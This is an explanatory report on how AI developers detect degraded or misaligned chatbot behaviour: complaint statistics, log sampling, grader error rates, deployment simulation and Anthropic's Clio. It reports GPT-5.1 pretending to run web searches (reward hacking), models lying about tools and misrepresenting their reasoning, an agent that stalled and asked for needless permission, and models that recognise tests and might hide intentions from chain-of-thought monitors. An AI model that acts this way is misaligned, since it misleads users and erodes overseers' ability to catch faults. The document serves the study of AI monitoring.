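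Reported conversations can greatly help in diagnosing a failure, as an exchange on the forum Hacker News showed in April 2026. A user posted the reference numbers of five sessions they had submitted as feedback, and Cherny, who writes there as bcherny, read all five. Telemetry showed that the sessions had used high effort, so the lower default could not be the cause. Claude had invented details such as a software version number in turns where it did no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason, and suggested turning it off. A user who tried this soon reported similarly poor results. Another reader was surprised that staff could apparently see users' sessions, and someone replied that, as far as they remembered, submitting feedback gives Anthropic permission.

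### How many complaints make a signal

Anthropic has not published its complaint rates, so the following ones are invented. Suppose that 0.5% of normal answers draw a complaint, and 2.5% of degraded ones do. If a share *d* of all answers is degraded, the overall complaint rate is:

0.5% × (1 − *d*) + 2.5% × *d*

The table applies this formula to a service that gives ten million answers a day, using the two shares of misrouted requests from August 2025.

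| Degraded answers | Complaint rate | Complaints a day | Share of complaints about degraded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 50,000 | 0% |
| 0.8% | 0.516% | 51,600 | 4% |
| 16% | 0.82% | 82,000 | 49% |

The rise from 50,000 to 51,600 is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. If users complained independently, chance would move the daily total by only about 220 in either direction, roughly a seventh of this rise.

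But the normal rate does not stay at 0.5%. People may complain more after an outage, a price rise or a popular post about Claude getting worse, and less at the weekend, when they bring it different tasks. Suppose these things move the rate by up to 5% either way, so that a normal day brings between 47,500 and 52,500 complaints. A total of 51,600 is then within the normal range, and if every total in that range were equally likely, an alarm set at 51,600 would go off on nearly one normal day in five. A larger service would have the same problem, because with a hundred million answers a day the effect of chance would be proportionally smaller, but the rate would still vary by up to 5% either way.

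Averaging over several weeks may not help much, because each day's drift may not be independent of the next. The effects of a new release or an angry mood among users can last for weeks. But 82,000 complaints would stand out on any day.

Reading the complaints would not help much at the lower level either. Only about one in 26 would concern a misrouted answer, and nothing in the text would link those complaints to each other. The rest would come from the usual badly written prompts, refusals and ordinary mistakes.

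A better method is to compare complaint rates for misrouted and normal answers from the same day. The 80,000 misrouted answers would produce 2,000 complaints, and the same number of normal answers would produce 400. An outage or a viral post would tend to raise the rate in both groups, so the fivefold difference would remain. But someone would first have to think to sort complaints by type of server, and a Reddit post does not show which server produced the answer. Anthropic admits that it had no clear way to connect online reports to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

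### The argument over GPT-4 in 2023

Anthropic's slow response is easier to understand in light of an earlier dispute. In the spring and summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse, and some believed OpenAI had weakened it to save money. OpenAI denied this, and some users called the denial gaslighting.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks, including identifying prime numbers. In a later version of the paper, which tested 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The older model, GPT-3.5, improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same questions.

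The first version of the paper had used only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". They thought neither model could really do the task. GPT-4's default guess had changed, which looked like a collapse in accuracy because the original test used only primes.

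They distinguished between a model's capabilities, which it acquires in its long initial training, and its behaviour, which developers adjust regularly afterwards. In the paper's code test, for example, the June model added explanatory text around its programs, so the output no longer ran without editing. The researchers counted this as a failure without checking whether the code itself was correct.

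The choice of composite numbers may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with any factor below 30, so a model could not identify a composite from its last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March model could recognise many of those by checking in its working whether they were even. The June model usually showed no working, even when the prompt asked for it, and the average answer length fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June. The March model may therefore have been better at easy cases without being able to test a difficult number properly.

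The users had noticed a real change in behaviour, but the evidence did not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that this distinction was little comfort to someone whose prompt had stopped working. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes James Zou, one of the paper's authors, as saying it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving or declining.

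Complaints can also rise when a model has not changed. When users complained that GPT-4 had got worse, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that its novelty had worn off and people were seeing flaws that had always been there. But Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems". Users said much the same things in both cases, including talk of gaslighting and secret cost-cutting.

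In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) describes a null test, which is one way to catch false alarms. A researcher takes two samples of answers from the same unchanged model and compares them as if they came from different versions. Any difference is noise, and a suspected decline has to exceed it. Kaplan considers the 2023 paper's closest equivalent to be its measure of how often one version disagreed with itself when asked again, which was 2.8% and 7.0%. Between March and June, GPT-4 changed 67.6% of its final answers on one counting task, a shift far too large to be noise. Ordinary users can't make this comparison because the good answers they remember from last month were to different questions.

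### Which change was to blame

The most thorough complaint of 2026 came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she filed a report on 2 April on GitHub, where Anthropic collects reports of problems with Claude Code. She had analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude, which used to read the relevant files before changing anything, now tended to start editing straight away. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports her finding that cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

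Laurenzo's report was much better evidence than "Claude feels stupid today", because it compared the same team's work over time, but it was less reliable about the cause. Laurenzo blamed updates from February and pointed to one that hid Claude's reasoning from users. In his first reply, Cherny said that this update affected only the display. Stored sessions no longer contained the hidden reasoning, so an analysis of those files could wrongly suggest that Claude was reasoning less. He accepted that two other changes, adaptive thinking in February and the lower default effort in March, might have reduced reasoning, but he defended the lower default as a good compromise for most users. Anthropic reversed that default within five days of Laurenzo's report.

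InfoQ judges that the symptoms she reported closely match the three causes Anthropic later named, although the company has not confirmed every claim. But the three causes do not include adaptive thinking, which Cherny had suspected after reading the five sessions. Adaptive thinking may have been harmless, or some users may have had a fourth problem that Anthropic did not describe.

Other evidence that circulated at the time was weaker than it looked. In the Fortune article *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. But the older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%. Those figures show that Claude often writes insecure code, but they provide almost no evidence of a decline in March. Nolan also reports that the security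 firm TrustedSec had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That would be a far more serious finding, but the article doesn't describe the method in enough detail to judge it.

### The delay and the remedies

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. Nolan reports that the company at first implied nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It then said it had made some changes for their benefit and had listed them in its public log of updates. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, the head of TrustedSec, welcomed the postmortem but said that "a month to get this out is crummy". Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at another AI company, complained that the dismissals made people question the quality of their own work. Users who blame themselves for a fault are less likely to report it.

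Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting inside Claude Code, but not every user saw the announcement. One user in the discussion under Cherny's first reply had not known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and estimated that he had lost about a day's work because of it. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, who wanted companies to acknowledge that they are investigating even before they know the cause. That seems reasonable, since Anthropic was looking into reports from early March and a short notice would have reassured users that they were not imagining things. It might also have led people who now expected bad answers to send more false reports, but the company already had plenty of those to sort through.

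Suspicion about Anthropic's motives has lasted longer. The company wrote in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet all three changes in 2026 reduced the text that Claude had to produce or process, and Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure during that period. Anthropic said it wanted to shorten waits and reduce customers' token use, and both reasons are plausible. The deletion bug was plainly an accident. But Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed when it lowered the effort setting, so users who thought it had chosen to make Claude Code think less were right about that.

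In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the systems that serve real users, and tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. Some of that work may have helped in 2026, when the company could immediately rule out a fault in the servers that run the model. The work did not prevent the new faults, which arose in Claude Code itself.

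As part of its 2026 remedies, Anthropic will have more employees use exactly the version that customers have. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through broad evaluations for each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines. Anthropic will also give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, after finding that Opus 4.7 could spot the deletion bug with that context while Opus 4.6 could not. The company reset every subscriber's usage allowance and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. It credited the discovery to users who had sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

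Gradual release is probably the most useful promise for detection. If 10% of users receive a change first, engineers can compare their complaints with everyone else's on the same day, which cancels out most of the drift. But Anthropic already released software to small groups first in 2025, and it promised the slower procedure in 2026 only for changes that might trade off against intelligence. The load-balancing change of 29 August 2025 would not have seemed to belong in that category.

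## GPT-5.1's pretended web searches and the review of logs

Programmers noticed Claude's decline because their code broke or the tool lost track of its task. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a ChatGPT model released in November 2025, had a fault that gave users no such sign. It sometimes used its web search tool as a calculator and then behaved as if it had run a search. OpenAI's researchers call this calculator hacking. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and they know of no other significant new misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions) in ChatGPT conversations from that period.

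Few users would complain about a pretended search, because they would have little reason to suspect one. Suppose someone asks what a £300,000 mortgage costs per month at today's interest rates. The model takes a rate from its training data, uses the browser tool to calculate the repayment, and presents the result as though it had looked it up. The arithmetic is correct and the figure is plausible. The user trusts it more than a guess because ChatGPT seems to have checked, and might not find out that the rate is a year old until they ask a bank.

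The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the model told users it had run a web search. Williams and colleagues use a weaker phrase, "behaving as though it performed a search", which could also describe a model that gave the impression of having searched without saying so.

Calculator hacking was almost invisible to users, and social media would hardly have helped to reveal it, since a screenshot of a correct sum is not interesting. A count of browser calls could even have been misleading, because it would include the fake searches and make the model appear to do more research than it did. But the behavior was fairly easy to see in the right conversation log, which keeps the text that the model sent to the tool, so a reviewer can see a sum where the search terms should be. The log also contains the model's chain of thought, the intermediate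 reasoning it writes before answering, which OpenAI does not show to the public in raw form.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies the habit as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what the rewards were meant to encourage. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write that GPT-5.1 had "learned to invoke search superficially". Rewarding the model for using the browser, whatever it typed, could teach such a habit. Their description is consistent with this explanation but does not show that it is the cause.

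OpenAI was searching logs for this kind of dishonesty within a month of GPT-5.1's release. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 11 December with GPT-5.2, reports that graders reading the chain of thought found answers that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions in 7.7% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's production traffic and 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. The conversations came from A/B tests before release.

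The December card mentions reward hacking but does not name calculator hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among behaviours that OpenAI's earlier research had found in GPT-5.1. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the fault within four months of releasing GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues do not say when it was discovered, so it is uncertain how long detection took.

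### From a pile of logs to a finding

Log review usually begins with a random sample, because searching for suspicious conversations would find more failures but not show how common they are. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled user messages from ChatGPT traffic after software had removed identifying details, and kept each conversation up to the sampled message. They excluded several kinds of traffic, including Temporary Chats and business accounts.

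GPT-5 Thinking then graded the sample for 20 categories of failure, each with a written description. "Lying about tools", for example, covers a model that misstates what a tool returned, and "confirmation hacking" covers one that keeps asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. The grader judged only the last reply in each conversation, but for categories involving misalignment it could also read the chain of thought.

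The graders' definitions greatly affect the results. At most, just under 1% of GPT-5.2's replies fell into any of the study's nine misalignment categories, while the December card reported 1.6% for deception alone. The two measurements also used different traffic, so both figures could be right, but a reader who compared them could mistake a change of method for an improvement in the model.

The next step is to group the flagged replies. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this for coding agents that its employees used, sorting the flags by the user's situation and by what the model had done wrong. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. Some of the groups that had grown since GPT-5.4 included cases where the agent treated existing work as its own or started changing things when the user had only asked a question, which would look like ordinary mistakes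 if seen one at a time.

People must also check the graders. In the same review, OpenAI's staff labelled 21 transcripts as severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The grader rated each transcript ten times, and 97.6% of its ratings were 3 or higher. For another 63 transcripts that people considered borderline, the figure was 69%. Twenty-one transcripts is a small sample, and a test like this can only include failures that somebody has already found.

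### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of replies and a reviewer examines *n* replies chosen at random. Each reply is free of the failure with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that the sample contains at least one case is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Prevalence of the failure | 1,000 replies | 100,000 replies | 1,000,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 in 100,000 | 30% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
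| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

Calculator hacking occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. A reviewer who read 1,000 replies would probably have seen no cases, while a sample of about 8,500 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one.

The formula also gives an upper limit on prevalence when reviewers find no failures. For small *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* replies is approximately *e* to the power −*np*, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A reviewer who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below about 3/*n*. Sheahan and Carroll give the example of 100,000 samples, for which the limit is 0.003%.

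Even a very large sample can miss failures that happen every day. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a one-in-10-million failure would occur about 260 times a day. A reviewer who examined a million random replies would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. For such cases, OpenAI recommends adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to provoke the worst behaviour.

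A sample can also contain a failure that nobody recognises. Before they looked at GPT-5.4's results, Williams and colleagues predicted that its conversations would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate above 2.86 per 100,000. They assumed that their automated audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. In about 700,000 conversations, a failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. The chance of missing at least one of ten such failures is therefore at most 5%.

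The audit found nothing new, so Williams and colleagues concluded with 95% confidence that no new kind of misalignment occurred at a rate above about 0.003%. The sampling part of this argument is sound. The assumption that the audit catches any misalignment that appears at least ten times is much less certain. Only one earlier success supports it, the detection of calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. Williams and colleagues already knew about calculator hacking when they ran that check, and they describe it as limited evidence.

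### How many flags are right

Rare failures cause another difficulty, because almost every reply the grader reads is innocent. Let *s* be the grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and *f* its false positive rate, the share of innocent replies that it flags by mistake. The share of its flags that are right is:

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Among 100,000 replies that include 35 real failures, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 31 or 32 of the failures and about 100 replies with no failure. Only about 24% of its flags would be correct, although it would classify more than 99.8% of all replies correctly.

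If people read every flag, they can discard the false ones, and 131 transcripts are a manageable pile. But a developer that publishes the raw count would report 131 failures per 100,000, nearly four times the true rate. In principle the count can be corrected. If *q* is the share of replies flagged, then:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The correction requires a very accurate value for *f*. If the false positive rate were 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the same 131 flags would mean about 13 failures per 100,000 instead of 35. To tell these rates apart, people would have to label far more than 10,000 innocent replies, because 10,000 would produce only about ten false positives at the lower rate and twelve at the higher.

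Published error rates for graders can be much worse than those in the example. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of whether models cheat on programming problems, found that GPT-5 as a judge missed 16.7% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 1% of honest solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had also found a miss rate of 16.7%, with a false positive rate of 4.6%. At a prevalence of 35 per 100,000, about 3% of flags would be correct with the *EvilGenie* rates, and fewer than 1% with METR's. Many of the *EvilGenie* errors were on ambiguous cases, and cheating was far more common in both tests than calculator hacking is in ChatGPT, so the rates may not apply there.

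The grader for calculator hacking must have raised far fewer false alarms. In one set of simulated conversations, described below, it flagged only 1.7 replies per 100,000. Its false positive rate there cannot have been much higher than that, because the flagged replies include any false positives. The flag rate does not limit how many failures the grader missed, because missed failures are counted as replies without a failure.

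### Searching where users become unhappy

A random sample consists mostly of conversations in which nothing went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to narrow the search for failures. Graders at OpenAI looked through past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything misaligned that might explain the change. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec.

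In one of them, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake from outdated sources and repeated the mistake when the user objected. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, with no backup, and the user lost all of their data. Sheahan notes that the grader would have struggled to find this fault without the user's complaint, because the code fit one reading of the request.

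Graders occasionally found harm to someone else because the user seemed distressed. ChatGPT had helped one user with a plan to make a girl cry, and the graders noticed the conversation because the user became anxious while waiting for her reply. They also found a possible romance scam, in which the user asked ChatGPT to polish pleas for a gift card that read like real distress. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch", and calmer pleas would probably have escaped notice.

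When violations are twice as common in conversations where the user's mood worsens, searching those conversations is more efficient but still misses most violations. Suppose the user's mood worsens in one conversation in ten. Those conversations would contain about 18% of violations, and the other 82% would occur where the user's mood did not worsen. Calculator hacking would mostly fall in the 82%, as would the flattery of April 2025, which made many users happier.

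OpenAI also tested the graders on a collection of harmless and problematic conversations that human experts had rated for severity. GPT-5 did better than the older model o3, which did better than o1. GPT-5's severity ratings were closer to the experts', and it had a higher F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of failures found. Sheahan concludes that models of a year earlier were not good enough for this work and expects later ones to improve further. That seems likely, but the test collection contained a much higher proportion of failures than normal traffic does, so the results are weaker evidence of how many false alarms GPT-5 would raise in ordinary conversations.

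As another check, the graders compared conversations from different models without being told which faults to expect. They found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These results match users' posts on social media and OpenAI's release notes, which suggests that the graders were detecting real differences, although people already knew about them.

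### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

Log review finds failures after users have encountered them. Williams and colleagues tried to find them before release with a method they call deployment simulation. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, they took people's conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Graders counted the failures in those replies. After GPT-5.4's release, the same graders counted failures in its real conversations to check the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

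Old conversations have an advantage over invented tests because models often recognise a test and may behave better in one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real use or tests, it classified 99% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Obvious clues in the traditional tests included exam-style questions and requests for a file with a standard name. Some of the real conversations it misjudged came from people who were informally testing ChatGPT or wanted help with homework.

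OpenAI's usual alternative to deployment simulation is a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously caused failures. The study compared the two methods on nine categories of forbidden content, such as harassment and extremism, across three model changes. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

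This comparison somewhat understates how well the challenging prompts predicted changes. Three of their six errors concerned extremism, where they produced no failures in either the old or the new model, so the prediction was no change. Simulation was right in nine of the other ten cases, and the challenging prompts in seven. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. None of these cases involved calculator hacking, because the challenging prompts covered only forbidden content.

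A useful forecast should also include how common a failure will be. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
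| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate and would have given OpenAI a clear warning. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Compared with GPT-5.2's rate, it implied that the behavior would almost disappear, but the behavior became three times as common. If it had been new in GPT-5.4, an audit could easily have missed it, because 200,000 simulated replies would have contained only three or four cases.

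### The failed comparison

Williams and colleagues had predicted in writing that simulation would also beat a simple forecast that assumes each failure will be as common in the new model as in the old one, but it did not. Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true, so a forecast that is far too low scores very badly. Calculator hacking accounted for nearly nine-tenths of simulation's deficit.

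They point out that simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is partly a result of how they chose the categories, because a forecast of no change is always off by at least that factor in them. Simulation was more accurate in only three of the nine categories with smaller changes, and nobody knows before a release which categories will have the larger changes.

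On this evidence, simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming last month's numbers would stay the same. It can still be more useful, because a forecast of no change cannot warn developers that a problem will get worse. A developer that saw the predicted rise in lying about tools could have looked for the cause before release. However, the next such warning might be a false alarm caused by a fault in the simulation.

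The timing of the forecasts is another reason for some caution. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use, but did not look at the results until the next day. The test against challenging prompts gave a *p*-value of 0.13 with the first forecasts and 0.006 with the new ones. The team later corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse, and the value rose to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this last result does not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

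The team traced most of the large errors to the simulated environment. To check, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. This should have reproduced the real failure rates, so any difference had to come from the simulation. The team had been running the model through different software than ChatGPT uses, which they say they have since corrected. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

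Failure rates also changed while the model stayed the same, and in the typical category they varied more during a single model's period of use than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during these periods, so the model itself may not be the cause. The researchers conclude that forecasts should use the most recent conversations available.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on other systems. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. At first, a judge mistook the simulated work for real work only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to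 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulating model could also consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only network services.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Because only OpenAI has its logs, the researchers tested whether outsiders could run a similar check by repeating the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat simulation also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

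Sheahan and Carroll report that GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking in WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in deployment. Those conversations were originally with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they contained no examples of the behavior for GPT-5.1 to copy. An outside researcher with access to GPT-5.1 and a grader designed to detect the behavior could apparently have measured it without OpenAI's private data.

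WildChat is much less useful for agents. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to agents as in the others. Calculator hacking is one of those six, so the good result for GPT-5.1 may have been partly luck.

Outsiders also can't normally read the chain of thought. Without it, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew more for concealed uncertainty, where a grader has to compare what the model told the user with how sure the model was in its reasoning. It was about three times as large when the grader saw only the tool calls and the answer.

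### Failures that graders share or cannot see

Public conversations let researchers compare models across companies, and Sheahan and Carroll used them to rank 15 models from four laboratories. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which they acknowledge might be biased towards other OpenAI models. When they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, it barely changed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the agreement is stronger evidence against a quirk of one judge than against a bias shared by both.

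Adding a second grader has the same weakness. If two graders each miss 16.7% of failures and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about 2.8%, but the pair may miss nearly as many as one grader alone if they were trained on similar data and tend to accept the same wrong answers. In the deployment study, GPT-5 graded its successors, so any failures that models in this family tend to miss would have lowered both the forecast and the measured rate. The forecast would then look accurate even though both numbers were too low.

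Graders are also much better at finding the kinds of failure that their instructions describe. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI took failures that people had labelled, deleted the relevant category from the grader's instructions and had it judge the cases again. The grader still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so the grader would flag most serious failures of an unfamiliar kind, but often at a level that reviewers seldom read. OpenAI says it is building further stages to pick out unusual cases from the lower levels.

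Some evidence lies outside the conversation. A grader that reads a confident answer about a company's profits may have no more information about them than the model that wrote it. For its factual tests, OpenAI gives the grader web access, which helps with public facts but not with a question about a user's own tenancy contract or an instruction that the user meant differently, as in the case of the Excel file.

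Privacy measures can also mislead a grader. Fabricated facts seemed to become more common in GPT-5.5's simulated ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI suspects that some of the increase was false positives caused by the software that removes personal details. A lower score for hateful content also came from false positives, in this case requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI permits.

Graders that look for deception depend heavily on a readable chain of thought. For example, to decide whether a model fabricated a fact, the grader checks its reasoning for signs that it had information to the contrary. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions. Measured deception could then fall because models had become more honest or because their reasoning revealed less, and researchers couldn't tell which from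 the count alone.

With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI began to monitor all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers rather than only a sample, which it says takes significant computing power. A system like this could examine every fake search, so sampling would no longer cause it to miss behavior as rare as one in 10 million. The grader's errors matter more at that scale. A grader with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 100,000 of every 100 million innocent replies, and people could read only a small part of those flagged.

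## Clio and the limits that privacy sets

A grader can find a failure only in a conversation that the developer is willing and allowed to examine. People tell chatbots about their debts, their illnesses and their employers' plans, and many would object if an engineer read those conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that lets its staff study millions of conversations without reading them. A model reads the conversations, and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them.

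*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) shows how the Clio system processes some conversations from WildChat. In one, a user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. The system first extracts "facets", which are attributes such as the language, the number of turns or the user's request. A simple program can count turns, but a small, cheap version of Claude has to summarise the request. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

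An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A larger version of Claude reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. The question about the graphics processor went into the cluster titled "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation". Claude then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. At the top level, the same question came under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

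Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

- The model that summarises a conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
- Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
- The model that describes a cluster has similar instructions to leave out private details.
- Another model, the auditor, reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

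Anthropic counts information about small groups as private too, for example details that would identify a business with 15 employees.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, so that they knew each chat's topic. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about drug manufacture, extremism and other worrying subjects, partly because Claude had written those chats evasively.

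In the privacy test, a model rated text from each stage on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant the text could identify a person or a small group. About 10% of raw conversations and about 1.5% of summaries scored 1 or 2, and no cluster description scored below 4. The paper's text gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, but its table of runs lists 25,000. Clio costs an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

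### What the clusters revealed

Clio's best-known discovery was a network of spam accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Clio grouped their conversations into one large cluster. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a grader that judged them one at a time would have passed them all. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them. They found another network because many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.

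These were abuses by users, and Clio was well suited to finding them because the conversations resembled each other. Clio has also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's own safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. For each cluster, the researchers compared how often the classifiers had flagged conversations with how worrying Claude judged those conversations to be. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

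When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and a few authorised employees can trace results back to accounts. It keeps all the privacy protections for research, including research by outsiders.

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of its sample, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic also tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot observe what people do after a conversation ends, and combining the two sources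 could help with this limit.

### Failures too rare for a cluster

Clio's privacy rules make rare failures hard to find. Suppose a chatbot gives tenants in one region the wrong notice period, and a researcher studies 250,000 conversations. Assume that Clio puts all these wrong answers in their own cluster, and that the cluster must contain at least 50 conversations. The table also gives the result for a minimum of 200.

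| Conversations affected | Expected cases in the sample | Chance of reaching 50 | Chance of reaching 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50 | 52% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

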